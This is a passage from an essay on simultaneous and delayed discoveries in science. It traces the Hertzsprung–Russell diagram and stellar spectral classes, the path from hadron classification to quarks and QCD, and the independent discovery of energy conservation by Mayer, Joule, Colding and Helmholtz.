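The formula is *M* = 0.5 + 2.2*n*, where *n* is the number of classes after A. Of the 218 stars with good data, 69% were within one magnitude of it and only 5% were more than two magnitudes away. Russell used the formula to estimate the distance of the Pleiades at 500 light-years, close to the modern figure of about 440. A second series of much more luminous stars, the giants, did not follow the formula. Their brightness varied little from class to class.

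Russell showed a graph of absolute magnitude against spectral class at the end of 1913 and published it in 1914. Astronomers now call it the Hertzsprung–Russell diagram. A diagonal band, the main sequence, runs from hot, luminous stars at the upper left to cool, faint ones at the lower right, and the giants lie above its cool end. About 90% of stars are on the main sequence, according to *Basic stellar observables* (2024).

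Hertzsprung had found the giants using proper motions and clusters, without needing parallaxes, but parallaxes let Russell put stars from all over the sky on one scale. Some of the data had been available for years. Shears (2026), in *Could John Ellard Gore have pre-empted the Hertzsprung-Russell diagram?*, plots a table of 42 stars that Gore, an Irish amateur astronomer, published in January 1905. The main sequence is visible, with Arcturus, Capella, Antares and Aldebaran above it. Gore never drew the graph, which Shears attributes partly to astronomers' habit of presenting results in tables. So few points probably would not have persuaded anyone in 1905, especially as two are badly out of place because their spectral classes were wrong or incomplete. But Gore already thought some of these stars were giants, so he might have understood the pattern.

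The word "giant" is justified by simple physics. A star of radius *R* and surface temperature *T* has luminosity

*L* = 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴,

where σ is a constant, 4π*R*² is the star's surface area and σ*T*⁴ is the energy each unit of area radiates per second. Suppose that two stars belong to the same class, and so have similar temperatures, but differ by 10 magnitudes. Each 5 magnitudes is a factor of 100, so one star is 100 × 100 = 10,000 times as luminous as the other. The temperatures cancel, which leaves *L*₁/*L*₂ = (*R*₁/*R*₂)², and the brighter star has √10,000 = 100 times the radius.

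*Astronomy and cosmogony*, by the physicist James Jeans, gives absolute magnitudes for a real pair of class M stars: −3.4 for Antares and 7.4 for Lacaille 8760. By the same calculation, Antares has about 145 times the radius of Lacaille 8760. These radius ratios are a little low because giants are somewhat cooler than dwarfs of the same class. If the larger star in the first example were 10% cooler, its radius would have to be 123 times the other's. In 1920, astronomers at Mount Wilson Observatory in California measured the angular diameter of Betelgeuse and found direct evidence that the star was enormous.

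### Saha's explanation of the classes

In 1912, Russell thought the classes differed mainly in surface temperature. The stars' colours suggested this, because hot bodies glow blue and cooler ones red. But nobody could explain why temperature made the lines of particular elements appear and disappear, and many astronomers suspected stars of different classes had different compositions.

Meghnad Saha, a 26-year-old lecturer in Calcutta, found the explanation in 1920. He treated the loss of an electron by an atom as a chemical reaction,

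Ca + *U* ⇌ Ca⁺ + e⁻,

where *U* is the energy needed to ionise calcium, that is, to remove the electron. Chemists already had a formula for the point at which such a reaction balances. If *x* is the fraction of atoms ionised, *P* the pressure in atmospheres, *T* the temperature in kelvins and *U* the energy in calories per mole, then

log₁₀ [*x*²*P*/(1 − *x*²)] = −*U*/(4.571*T*) + 2.5 log₁₀ *T* − 6.5.

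For calcium, *U* is about 140,000. At 6,000 K the right-hand side is about −2.2, so 8% of the atoms are ionised at a pressure of one atmosphere. At 10,000 K and the same pressure, 85% are ionised. Lowering the pressure also increases ionisation, to 99% at 6,000 K and a ten-thousandth of an atmosphere.

Neutral and ionised calcium absorb different wavelengths. The main line of neutral calcium is strong in class M and disappears by class B, while two lines of ionised calcium become very strong around class A and disappear in the hottest O stars. Saha calculated that calcium is almost completely ionised at about 13,000 K, so the B stars where the neutral line is barely visible are at roughly that temperature. The lines of ionised calcium vanish when the atoms lose a second electron, at about 20,000 K. Saha applied the same reasoning to other elements and turned the whole sequence into a temperature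 scale. Temperature explained the order of the Harvard classes, as Moseley's atomic number had explained the order of the periodic table.

Saha did not discover the equation. *How the Saha Ionization Equation Was Discovered* (Choudhuri, 2018) explains that the German chemist John Eggert had already applied it to stars, but only for hydrogen. Saha realised that laboratory experiments had supplied values of *U* for many other elements, and he knew about the puzzles of stellar spectra from Agnes Clerke's popular astronomy books. Ionisation was a bridging concept because it let him use laboratory results to make predictions about stars. For example, he predicted that rubidium, whose lines were missing from the ordinary solar spectrum because nearly all its atoms were ionised, would show lines in sunspots, which are cooler. In July 1921 he wrote to Mount Wilson to ask someone to look, and within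 a month Russell replied that rubidium was there.

Saha's details were less reliable. He assumed the Sun's surface was 7,500 K, when it is close to 5,800 K, and treated the gas as if it contained only one element. Ralph Fowler and Arthur Milne in England then rederived the theory on firmer foundations. Later physics also explained Maury's sharp lines. In a dense atmosphere, the electric fields of passing ions disturb hydrogen atoms and blur their lines. The atmospheres of giants are too thin for this to happen much.

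### Payne and the abundance of hydrogen

Cecilia Payne, a graduate student at Harvard, applied the improved theory to the observatory's photographs in her 1925 thesis. She estimated the relative abundances of 18 elements and found that stars of different classes had broadly the same composition. She also found that hydrogen was about a million times as abundant as the metals and that helium was extremely abundant.

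Most astronomers believed that stars had roughly the same mix of elements as the Earth's crust. Russell, who was reviewing the thesis, told Payne in January 1925 that her result for hydrogen was "clearly impossible". The published thesis kept the figures but described them as "almost certainly not real". In 1929 Russell made his own analysis of 56 elements in the Sun and got the same result for hydrogen as Payne. He gave her only brief credit, according to *The Chemical Composition of the Sun* (2025), and for decades astronomers cited his paper for the discovery.

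DeVorkin (2010), in *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, argues that Russell's advice was in line with the standards he applied to other junior astronomers, but accepts that Payne faced considerable discrimination. There were scientific grounds for caution, since physicists could not yet calculate how strongly an atom should absorb each line, and the British astronomer Arthur Eddington's successful model of stellar interiors assumed an Earth-like composition. Payne's figures for hydrogen and helium were also in the wrong order by modern estimates. These are reasons to doubt the exact numbers, but hardly to call the abundance of hydrogen impossible. Payne wrote that Russell could decide the fate of someone like her "with a word", so her disclaimer is weak evidence that his arguments had convinced her.

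### Russell's theory of stellar evolution

Russell had used the diagram to develop a theory of how stars age. A ball of gas heats up as it contracts under its own gravity, and as long as it obeys the ordinary gas laws, its central temperature is inversely proportional to its radius. In Russell's theory, a star began as a large, cool red giant. It contracted and heated up through the classes from M to B until its gas became too dense to obey those laws. It then cooled, moving down the main sequence to become a faint red dwarf. Lockyer had proposed a similar rise and fall in temperature in the 1880s.

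The theory fitted the evidence well. Russell estimated that M giants had about 1/15,000 of the Sun's density, G giants 1/250 and B stars 1/7, while the faint red dwarfs were denser than the Sun. Ordering the stars from least to most dense therefore gave exactly the path he proposed. The theory also implied that stars are hottest at a density somewhat below that of water, and the hottest classes averaged about a fifth of water's density.

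Eddington undermined the theory in 1924. He calculated how the luminosity of a star made of ideal gas should depend on its mass, and dwarfs fitted the result as well as giants did. At the temperatures inside a star, atoms lose most of their electrons and become so small that even very dense matter can behave as a gas. Dwarfs therefore would not have to start cooling at the density Russell had supposed.

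Eddington's work also implied that stars on the main sequence are ordered by mass. Russell had estimated that they ranged from about 7 times the Sun's mass for class B stars to less than the Sun's mass for red dwarfs, so a star moving down the sequence would have to lose most of its mass. For some years astronomers thought this happened, because stars might shine by converting their matter into energy. In the late 1930s the physicist Hans Bethe and others worked out how stars get their energy by fusing hydrogen, which Payne had found to be so abundant, into helium. Fusion converts only about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass into energy. A star of 7 solar masses could therefore lose at most about 0.05 solar masses, far too little to move it down the sequence.

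Astronomers still had to explain the giants. *Inverse Problems in Asteroseismology* (2018) describes two attempts from 1938. The physicist George Gamow assumed that a star's interior stays well mixed, and his model stars never became giants. The Estonian astronomer Ernst Öpik dropped that assumption. When the hydrogen in the core of his model star ran out, fusion continued in a shell around it, and the star moved from the main sequence to the giants. Red giants are a late stage in a star's life, not an early one as Russell had thought.

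Russell's mistake was easy to make because the diagram shows many stars at one moment. The same bands could appear if stars moved along them in either direction, or if most stars hardly moved at all. His densities were good evidence of what giants and dwarfs are like, but not of which came first.

The classes survived because they never depended on the theory. Astronomers define them by comparison with standard stars, so Alpha Piscium has stayed in class A3 since the 1940s even though estimates of its temperature have changed, as Maíz Apellániz and colleagues point out. Astronomers also still call hot classes "early" and cool ones "late", terms that reflect the abandoned idea that stars cool along the sequence as they age.

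## From the many hadrons to the quark model

Physicists sorted the hadrons into families in 1961 and had an explanation for the families by 1964, a much shorter gap than in chemistry or astronomy. Most physicists took another ten years to believe the explanation. Hadrons are particles that interact through the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, and the most familiar are the proton and neutron. By the 1960s physicists knew of more than 100, according to CERN's *59 new hadrons and counting*.

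### Bubble chambers and shared tables

In 1947 George Rochester and Clifford Butler photographed the tracks of two unknown particles produced by cosmic rays. They saw no more for two years. With accelerators, physicists no longer had to rely on luck to find such particles. The Bevatron at Berkeley, which started up in 1954, accelerated protons to 6.3 GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV, and a proton's mass is equivalent to 938 MeV).

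Physicists also needed a better way to record the collisions. Donald Glaser had invented the bubble chamber, a vessel of liquid kept under pressure so that it does not boil. When the operators suddenly lower the pressure, bubbles form along the paths of charged particles, and a camera photographs them. Alvarez (1969), in *Recent Developments in Particle Physics*, describes how the Berkeley group went from a chamber 4 inches across in 1954 to one 72 inches long in 1959. A magnetic field bends the tracks, and for a particle with the charge of a proton,

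momentum (in GeV/*c*) ≈ 0.3 × field (in teslas) × radius of the track (in metres).

The 72-inch chamber had a magnetic field of 1.5 teslas, so a particle whose track had a radius of 2 metres had a momentum of about 0.9 GeV/*c*.

Many hadrons decay too soon to leave a track, but physicists can detect them from what they decay into. Suppose a collision produces a pion (a light hadron) and a Λ (a neutral hadron somewhat heavier than the proton). If both came from one short-lived particle, its mass *M* follows from their energies *E* and momenta *p*. In units where the speed of light is 1,

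*M*² = (*E*₁ + *E*₂)² − (**p**₁ + **p**₂)².

Pairs that did not come from a single particle give a smooth spread of values. In 1960 Alvarez's group announced a peak at 1,385 MeV, from a particle that lasts about 10⁻²³ seconds and travels at most a few nuclear radii.

Other groups then began looking for peaks, but chance can produce convincing ones. Alvarez's group wrote a program that generated 100 artificial graphs from a smooth curve, then hid the real graph among them. The first experimenter to take this test judged two of the artificial graphs significant and dismissed his own.

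With so many particles, physicists needed an agreed list. Murray Gell-Mann and Arthur Rosenfeld published tables of particle properties in 1957. Symmetry's *Particle Data Book* reports that Rosenfeld and Walter Barkas decided to update the masses and lifetimes before the 1957 article was in print. In 1958 they issued a summary on a wallet card. The Particle Data Group grew out of this work, and CERN Library's *Review of Particle Physics* traces the group's present tables directly to that article.

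The Particle Data Group combines results from different laboratories and allows for disagreement between them. For example, the average of 100 ± 1 and 104 ± 1 is 102, with a nominal error of 0.7. The two results are too far apart for that error to be believable, so the group multiplies it by √[χ²/(*N* − 1)]. Here *N* is the number of measurements, and χ² is found by dividing each measurement's distance from the average by its error, squaring the results and adding them up. In this example the factor is √8, or about 2.8, and the listed value would be 102 ± 2. The group added 2,143 measurements to its existing 44,695 for the 2022 edition. Like the Harvard classes of stars, the tables did not depend on any theory of what they listed.

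### Strangeness

The particles that Rochester and Butler found were called strange because they lasted much longer than expected. The strong force produced them easily, so it should also have broken them up in about 10⁻²¹ seconds, but they typically survived for about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds. Abraham Pais suggested that the strong force makes these particles only in pairs. Once the members of a pair separate, each can decay only through the weak force, which acts far more slowly.

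Gell-Mann and, independently, Kazuhiko Nishijima turned this idea into a rule in the 1950s. They gave each hadron a whole number *S*, its strangeness. The strong force leaves the total strangeness unchanged, while a weak decay can change it by 1. A pion and a proton, both with *S* = 0, can therefore produce a Λ (*S* = −1) and a K meson (*S* = +1). The Λ on its own can decay into a proton and a pion only through the weak force.

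Strangeness is related to electric charge by

*Q* = *I*₃ + (*B* + *S*)/2.

*Q* is the charge in units of the proton's charge. The baryon number *B* is 1 for baryons (the proton, the neutron and their heavier relatives), −1 for their antiparticles and 0 for mesons such as the pion. *I*₃ distinguishes hadrons that differ in charge but are otherwise nearly identical. It is +½ for the proton and −½ for the neutron, and +1, 0 and −1 for the three pions.

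Since *I*₃ averages zero over such a group, the group's average charge must be (*B* + *S*)/2. Physicists knew of a negative baryon, the Ξ⁻, with strangeness −2. Its group should have an average charge of (1 − 2)/2 = −½, which requires a neutral partner. Neither this partner nor its immediate decay products left a track, but Alvarez's team later identified it by calculating the missing energy and momentum. The rules worked even though nobody knew what strangeness was, and Alvarez compared Gell-Mann's achievement to guessing the meaning of hieroglyphs.

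### The eightfold way and the omega-minus

In 1961 Gell-Mann and the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman independently found a way to group strange and ordinary hadrons in the same families. The strong force acts almost identically on protons and neutrons, so replacing them with mixtures of the two would hardly change its effects. They used SU(3), the set of such replacements for three basic states instead of two. If the strong force has this symmetry, hadrons must come in families of certain sizes, including 1, 8, 10 and 27, with a fixed pattern of charge and strangeness in each.

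The proton, the neutron, the Λ, three Σ particles and two Ξ particles form a family of eight, so Gell-Mann called the scheme the eightfold way. Seven known mesons fitted another family of eight, and physicists found the eighth, the η, in 1961 in film from the 72-inch chamber.

The symmetry is only approximate, because an exact one would give every member of a family the same mass. Gell-Mann and Susumu Okubo worked out how the masses should differ if the symmetry fails in the simplest way. For the eight baryons, writing N for the average of proton and neutron,

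(*m*(N) + *m*(Ξ))/2 = (3*m*(Λ) + *m*(Σ))/4.

The left side is about 1,129 MeV and the right side about 1,135.

In the family of ten, the same assumption makes the masses equally spaced:

| Strangeness | Number of particles | Charges | Mass (MeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1, 0, +1, +2 | 1,232 |
| −1 | 3 | −1, 0, +1 | 1,385 |
| −2 | 2 | −1, 0 | 1,533 |
| −3 | 1 | −1 | unknown in 1962 |

The particles at 1,533 MeV, announced at a conference in Geneva in 1962, fitted a family of ten. The mass gaps between successive groups of known particles in this family are 153 and 148 MeV, so the tenth particle, the omega-minus, should have a mass of about 1,680 MeV. The nine known particles could also have belonged to a family of 27, but that family would have included baryons with positive strangeness, which experiments had shown no sign of.

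The omega-minus also had to live long enough to leave a track, because it was too light to decay by the strong force. Such a decay would have to produce particles with a total strangeness of −3, and the lightest suitable pair, a Ξ and a K meson, has a mass of about 1,810 MeV. In 1964 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York found the omega-minus in a search through 80,000 bubble-chamber photographs. Its mass is 1,672 MeV. Physicists had correctly predicted the particle from a pattern they could not explain, as Mendeleev had done with gallium.

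### Quarks and the case against them

The simplest family in SU(3) has three members, but no known hadrons belonged to it. In January 1964 Gell-Mann, at Caltech, and George Zweig, at the European laboratory CERN, separately proposed that hadrons consist of three kinds of more basic particles. Gell-Mann called them quarks and Zweig called them aces. *Archeology and evolution of QCD* (2016) points out that a paper by André Petermann with a similar idea had reached a journal on 30 December 1963.

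A baryon contains three quarks, so each quark has a baryon number of ⅓. The formula for charge then gives

- up: ½ + ⅙ = +⅔
- down: −½ + ⅙ = −⅓
- strange: 0 + (⅓ − 1)/2 = −⅓.

A proton is two up quarks and a down quark, with a charge of ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, and the omega-minus is three strange quarks. Strangeness is the number of strange quarks, with a minus sign. The equal mass steps in the family of ten follow if a strange quark is about 150 MeV heavier than an up or down quark. Quarks also explain the sizes of the families. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to choose three quarks in order, and SU(3) divides these into families of 10, 8, 8 and 1. A quark and an antiquark can combine in 9 ways, which divide into families of 8 and 1.

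Zweig had a further reason to think that hadrons have parts. The φ meson decays mostly into two K mesons, even though this releases only about 32 MeV. Decay into a pion and a ρ meson would release about three times as much energy, but it is rare. *Quarks and quantum statistics* (2011) notes that this went against Richard Feynman's dictum that anything possible in strong interactions happens. Zweig proposed that the φ contains a strange quark and a strange antiquark. Each ends up in one of the K mesons, whereas a pion and a ρ contain neither.

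According to *Half a Century with Quarks* (2014), the theorist Léon Van Hove stopped Zweig from submitting his paper for publication and wanted his CERN seminar cancelled, although *Archeology and evolution of QCD* leaves it open whether anyone forbade the talk. Gell-Mann was more cautious than Zweig. He suggested that a search at accelerators would help reassure physicists of "the non-existence of real quarks". *50 Years of Quantum Chromodynamics* (2022) likens his use of quarks to a French recipe in which the cook bakes a pheasant between two slices of veal and then discards the veal.

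There were good reasons to doubt that quarks were real. A particle with charge ⅓ should be easy to recognise because it ionises only a ninth as many atoms along its path as a proton at the same speed. The lightest quark should also be stable, since it could not decay into particles with whole-number charges. Yet nobody found a free quark, which *Resource Letter* (2010) lists as a challenge to the model. Quarks might have been too heavy for accelerators to produce, but then the energy binding them together would have to cancel almost all their mass. It would be surprising if simple sums of quark masses still gave the right hadron masses.

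The exclusion principle posed another problem. It forbids two identical particles with half-integer spin, such as electrons or quarks, from occupying the same state. The omega-minus contains three strange quarks, all apparently in the lowest orbit with their spins pointing the same way.

### The bootstrap programme

Geoffrey Chew at Berkeley and his colleagues proposed instead that no hadron was more basic than any other. Each was a composite of other hadrons, held together by the exchange of hadrons. They hoped that only one set of particles would be consistent with this arrangement and with general principles such as the conservation of probability. Theorists called the programme the bootstrap, after the phrase about pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps.

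The ρ meson was a test case. Two pions attract each other by exchanging a ρ, and if the attraction is strong enough, they form a short-lived particle with the properties of a ρ. A theorist can assume a mass for the exchanged ρ, calculate the mass of the one that forms, and adjust the assumption until the two agree. Early calculations produced such a particle, but it generally decayed much too quickly. Nobody could do a full calculation, because it would have had to include every hadron at once.

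The bootstrap was still a reasonable choice in the mid-1960s. It did not include quarks, which explained why no free quarks had been found, and it dealt only with quantities that physicists could measure. Work associated with it also drew attention to a new regularity, that spin rises roughly in proportion to the square of the mass among hadrons of the same type. For example, three relatives of the proton with spins of 3/2, 7/2 and 11/2 have squared masses of about 1.5, 3.8 and 5.9 GeV². But the bootstrap had no simple explanation for why known hadrons fell only into the families that two or three quarks can form.

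### Scattering, colour and charm

From 1967 physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center (SLAC) and MIT fired electrons at protons hard enough to break the protons up, a process called deep inelastic scattering. They measured the energy *E*′ and angle θ of each electron that came out. If it went in with energy *E*, it lost *ν* = *E* − *E*′, and the severity of the collision was

*q*² = 4*EE*′ sin²(θ/2).

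If a proton's charge were spread smoothly through it, violent collisions would be very rare. The experimenters found far more of them than they had expected. As James Bjorken at SLAC had predicted, the results also depended mainly on one combination of the measurements, *x* = *q*²/(2*Mν*), where *M* is the proton's mass. Feynman explained this by supposing that the electron bounces off a single pointlike part of the proton, which carries a fraction *x* of the proton's momentum. For example, a 10 GeV electron that comes out at 10° with 5 GeV has hit a part carrying about 16% of the momentum.

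Neutrino experiments helped show that these parts were quarks. Electrons scatter from a quark in proportion to the square of its charge, but electric charge does not affect neutrinos. In material with equal numbers of up and down quarks, the average squared charge is ½(4/9 + 1/9) = 5/18. In the early 1970s, physicists compared electron results with neutrino results from CERN, and the ratio matched 5/18 within the errors. Gell-Mann and Zweig had chosen the charges to fit families of hadrons, so the match was consilience in Whewell's sense. Quarks had become a bridging concept between the classification of hadrons and the scattering experiments.

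Theorists solved the exclusion problem by giving quarks another property, colour, with three possible values. The three strange quarks in the omega-minus have different colours and so are not in the same state. This may sound like an excuse, but it had independent consequences. When an electron and a positron annihilate, the rate at which they produce hadrons, divided by the rate at which they produce muons, should be

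*R* = (number of colours) × (sum of the squared quark charges).

For up, down and strange quarks the sum is ⅔, so *R* should be 2 with three colours and ⅔ without them. At energies where only these quarks matter, measurements gave a little over 2.

In 1973 David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer found that a force acting on colour would become weaker at short distances, a property called asymptotic freedom. To a first approximation, its strength is

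α = 12π / [(33 − 2*n*) ln(*q*²/Λ²)],

where *n* is the number of kinds of quark involved and Λ is an energy scale set by experiment. With *n* = 3 and Λ = 0.25 GeV, α falls from about 0.5 at *q* = 1 GeV to 0.2 at 10 GeV. A quark struck very hard therefore behaves almost as if it were free. At larger distances the force is so strong that quarks stay in combinations with no overall colour, which explains why nobody had found one alone. The resulting theory is quantum chromodynamics, or QCD.

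In November 1974 groups at Brookhaven and SLAC announced the same new particle, the J/ψ, with a mass of about 3,100 MeV. It lasted roughly a thousand times longer than physicists expected of such a heavy hadron. Theorists had already proposed a fourth quark, charm, to explain why certain weak decays were rare. If the J/ψ was a charm quark and its antiquark, it would ordinarily split into two charmed mesons, much as the φ splits into two K mesons. But the lightest pair of charmed mesons has a mass of about 3,730 MeV, so the J/ψ is too light to split this way and decays by a much slower route. Physicists found the charmed mesons in 1976, and by then few of them doubted quarks.

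### Pickering's sociological account

Andrew Pickering, a sociologist who had trained as a physicist, argued in *Constructing Quarks* (1984) that the evidence had not made this outcome inevitable. He held that physicists can always reinterpret an experiment or adjust a theory, so they can never choose between theories on data alone. On his account, quarks prevailed largely because they gave theorists problems they already knew how to solve and experimenters new things to measure.

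Charm is a good example for him. Theorists at first had several explanations of the J/ψ, and the charm model had difficulties. It predicted that *R* would rise to about 3.3 at higher energies, but early measurements were closer to 5. Part of the excess came from the tau, a heavy relative of the electron that physicists had not yet identified. Theorists persisted with charm anyway, partly because they could treat the J/ψ much like a hydrogen atom.

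The historian Peter Galison gave a different account in *How Experiments End* (1987). He studied one of Pickering's examples, the collisions called neutral currents, in which a neutrino remains a neutrino. One American group expected to find none and drafted a paper reporting their absence, but changed its mind because it could not make the signal go away. Pickering is probably right that convenience influenced what physicists worked on. But convenience doesn't easily explain why scattering experiments agreed with charges that Gell-Mann and Zweig had worked out from unrelated facts.

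### New hadrons at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists are still finding hadrons. They had discovered 85 at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) by June 2026, according to Harris's *LHCb discovers the final missing member of a doubly charmed particle family*. The latest was a baryon with two charm quarks and a strange quark, which physicists had predicted more than 50 years earlier. The LHCb experiment found it and reports a mass of about 3,727 MeV, as expected, in *Observation of the doubly charmed baryon Ωcc* (2026).

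Other hadrons do not fit the old pattern of two or three quarks. In an earlier count, *A bestiary of exotic hadrons* (Koppenburg and Pappagallo, 2024) classed 23 of 75 hadrons as exotic. These include pentaquarks, with four quarks and an antiquark, which LHCb first found in 2015, and tetraquarks, with two quarks and two antiquarks. Some caution is reasonable, because ten experiments reported evidence for a different pentaquark about twenty years ago, and that evidence disappeared when physicists analysed more data. But the LHC evidence for exotic hadrons is much stronger, and several experiments have seen some of the same particles.

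Exotic hadrons fit the idea of quarks. Gell-Mann's 1964 paper mentioned combinations of more than three quarks, and QCD allows any combination with no overall colour. But exotic hadrons also show how little physicists can predict from QCD, even though they know its equations. At the low energies that matter inside a hadron, the strength of the strong force, α, is too large for the usual approximations, and computer simulations are slow and limited in precision. Physicists disagree about whether some tetraquarks are compact clusters of quarks or loosely bound pairs of mesons, and they have no complete set of families for exotic hadrons. Koppenburg and Pappagallo say the subject is in its "taxonomy stage", as chemistry was for Mendeleev.

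The simple quark model can also go wrong for particles that look ordinary. LHCb's *Discovery of a beauty strange particle with unexpected properties* (2026) describes a meson containing a bottom (or "beauty") quark and a strange quark, one of them an antiquark. Its mass is 5,699 MeV, well below what the model predicts. It is too light to decay into a B meson and a K meson, which have a combined mass of about 5,773 MeV, and this helps explain why it lasts unusually long. It might be related to a known meson by a symmetry of QCD that the simple model leaves out, or it might contain extra quarks. Zuo (2026), in *Discovery of an unexpectedly light and narrow beauty-strange state*, calls it the first unconventional hadron with a single bottom quark.

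## Energy conservation as a simultaneous discovery

The law of energy conservation had at least four independent inventors, compared with two for the quark model. Under this law, the total energy of an isolated system never changes, although energy can change form, for example from motion to heat. Julius Robert Mayer, James Prescott Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz each proposed a version of it between 1842 and 1847. Historians disagree about how independent they were and whether they had found the same thing.

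### What physicists knew by 1840

Mechanics already had a conservation law for motion without friction. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange derived an equation that, for a single body of mass *m* and speed *v*, amounts to

½*mv*² + Φ = constant,

where Φ depends only on the body's position. For a stone near the ground, Φ is its weight multiplied by its height, so a falling stone loses Φ as it gains speed. Physicists called *mv*² the *vis viva*, or living force. If the stone lands in mud, its living force disappears, but Lagrange's theorem did not cover such cases, so nobody had to explain where it went.

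Most physicists thought heat was a fluid, caloric, which nothing could create or destroy. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared the steam engine to a watermill. In his theory, caloric does work by passing from a hot boiler to a cold condenser, as water does by falling, and the same amount of caloric comes out as went in. Count Rumford had found evidence against caloric in the 1790s, when he showed that boring a cannon produced a great deal of heat by friction, but few physicists changed their minds.

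Experimenters had also learned to produce one "force" of nature from another, and the textbook chapter *The Conservation of Energy* describes many examples. Alessandro Volta's battery, invented in 1800, produced electric currents, apparently from chemical reactions. Hans Christian Ørsted found in 1820 that a current moves a magnetised needle, and Michael Faraday later produced a current by moving a magnet. Thomas Seebeck produced a current by heating a junction of copper and bismuth. Physiologists compared breathing to slow combustion, but combustion seemed to explain only part of an animal's heat.

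Some scientists were already reasoning from the idea that power cannot come from nothing. In *Employment Before Formulation*, Katzir (2019) finds such arguments in work on light, electricity, engines and animal heat from the late 1810s on. Faraday, for example, rejected the theory that a battery's current comes merely from contact between two metals, because the battery could then do work for ever without using anything up. He had no general law or definition of energy, but he still used the argument to decide between two theories.

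### Mayer's calculation

Mayer, a German physician, sailed to the Dutch East Indies in 1840 as a ship's doctor and noticed that his patients' venous blood was unusually red. According to Skulls in the Stars' *John Tyndall rescues Julius Mayer, 1862* (2023), he realised that the body uses less oxygen to keep warm in a hot climate, and this started him thinking about how causes pass into effects.

In *Remarks on the Forces of Inorganic Nature* (1842), Mayer argued that because a cause equals its effect, a "force" (roughly what we call energy) can change form but not disappear. When we rub two metal plates together, motion stops and heat appears. Since he could find no other effect of the motion and no other source for the heat, he concluded that the motion had turned into heat. He then asked how far a weight must fall to produce enough heat to warm an equal weight of water by 1 °C.

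He found the answer from the properties of air, and the calculation is easy to follow with modern values. A calorie is the heat that warms 1 gram of water by 1 °C, and a joule (J) is roughly the work of lifting 100 grams by 1 metre. Warming a gram of air by 1 °C takes about 0.171 calories in a closed vessel but 0.240 in a cylinder with a piston that lets the air expand, a difference of 0.069. At room temperature the gram of air occupies about 830 cubic centimetres and expands by 1/293 of that, or 2.8 cubic centimetres. Pushing back the atmosphere by this much takes 0.287 J of work. If the extra heat has become work, then

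0.287 J / 0.069 cal ≈ 4.2 J per calorie.

Mayer calculated a fall of 365 metres, or about 3.6 J per calorie. The modern figure is 427 metres. His figure was low mainly because he used an old measurement of the specific heat of air that was about 10% too high.

The calculation assumes that an expanding gas uses heat only to do work against the atmosphere. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac had published evidence for this in 1807, when he let air rush into an empty vessel and found little overall change in temperature, but Mayer did not mention it in 1842. He instead compared the compression of a gas to the fall of a weight, which in his view reduced the Earth's volume. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, called this a "false analogy" in *On the dynamical theory of heat* (1851). Thomson was right about the analogy, although Mayer's assumption about expansion is very nearly true.

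### Joule's experiments

Joule, the son of a Manchester brewer, built electric motors and wanted to know how much work they could do for each pound of zinc their batteries consumed. This question led him to investigate the heat that currents produce.

In *On the Calorific Effects of Magneto-Electricity* (1843), Joule described spinning a coil of wire in a tube of water between the poles of an electromagnet. The motion produced a current, which heated the coil and the water. Falling weights turned the apparatus, and Joule compared the weights he needed with the magnet on and off. In one experiment the difference was 4.75 pounds, and the weights fell 517 feet while the apparatus produced enough heat to warm a pound of water by 2.74 °F. Warming a pound of water by one degree therefore took 4.75 × 517 / 2.74 = 896 foot-pounds of work.

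He also ran the machine in reverse, as a motor. The circuit then gave off less heat than the battery's chemical reactions should have produced, and the missing heat corresponded to the work done by the motor, at 1,026 foot-pounds per degree. This was evidence that heat could disappear, which was impossible if caloric was indestructible. But Joule's thirteen experiments gave results ranging from 587 to 1,040, with an average of 838, and he attributed the differences to experimental error.

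The paddle wheel was a simpler test because it did not involve electricity. Joule's 1845 letter, reprinted with *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*, describes a brass wheel that turned in a can of water. Two 4-pound weights drove it by falling 12 yards, and Joule wound them up again 16 times before he measured the temperature. He made nine runs, and nine more trials to allow for heat exchanged with the surrounding air. The result was 890, well above his other figures. Averaging the results of three kinds of experiment gave him 817. He suggested that readers in Wales or Scotland check whether water is warmer at the bottom of a waterfall. By his figures, Niagara should warm the river by about a fifth of a degree.

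Joule had much better apparatus for the experiments in his 1850 paper, also titled *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat*. In the water experiments, two lead weights of about 29 pounds each fell 63 inches, 20 times over. The falls did about 6,100 foot-pounds of work but warmed the apparatus by little more than half a degree Fahrenheit, so he used thermometers he could read to about 1/200 of a degree. When he rubbed pieces of cast iron together, he subtracted the energy lost as sound, which he estimated by comparing the noise with that of a cello string.

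| Published | Method | Foot-pounds per pound of water per °F | Joules per calorie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | Currents in a spinning coil | 838 | 4.51 |
| 1843 | Water forced through narrow tubes | 770 | 4.14 |
| 1845 | Cooling of expanding air | 795 | 4.28 |
| 1845 | Paddle wheel in water | 890 | 4.79 |
| 1847 | Paddle wheel in water, oil and mercury | 782 to 788 | 4.20 to 4.24 |
| 1850 | Friction of water, mercury and cast iron | 773 to 775 | 4.16 to 4.17 |

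Joule thought his final value, 772, might be slightly too high. The modern value is about 778, so his was slightly too low, partly because the degrees on a mercury thermometer are not perfectly even. The history of his results in the 1850 paper leaves out the 890, which makes the figures seem to improve more smoothly than they did. But by then the results from three very different materials agreed to within 0.3%.

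### Colding and Helmholtz

Colding was a Danish engineer who had studied under Ørsted. *Conservation and controversy* (Kragh, 2009) explains that he started from a religious belief that the forces of nature expressed God's essence and so could not perish. When he took the idea to Ørsted in 1840, Ørsted advised him to support it with experiments on friction. By 1843 Colding had found that the heat produced was proportional to the work, but he did not calculate the ratio until 1847, when he obtained about 3.7 J per calorie. His 1843 paper came out only in 1856, in Danish, and few people outside Scandinavia knew of his work.

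Helmholtz, a Prussian army surgeon, gave the law its most general mathematical form in *On the Conservation of Force* (1847). He started from two assumptions and showed that they were equivalent. The first was that nobody can get unlimited work out of nothing, and the second was that all forces are attractions or repulsions between points and depend only on the distance between them. The first implies that the work available between two points is the same by every route. If a body gained more speed in moving from A to B than it needed to return by another route, it could go round repeatedly and gain speed each time. The second implies that Lagrange's equation holds for any collection of particles. If heat is the motion of particles too small to see, living force that seems to disappear in friction has only moved to those particles.

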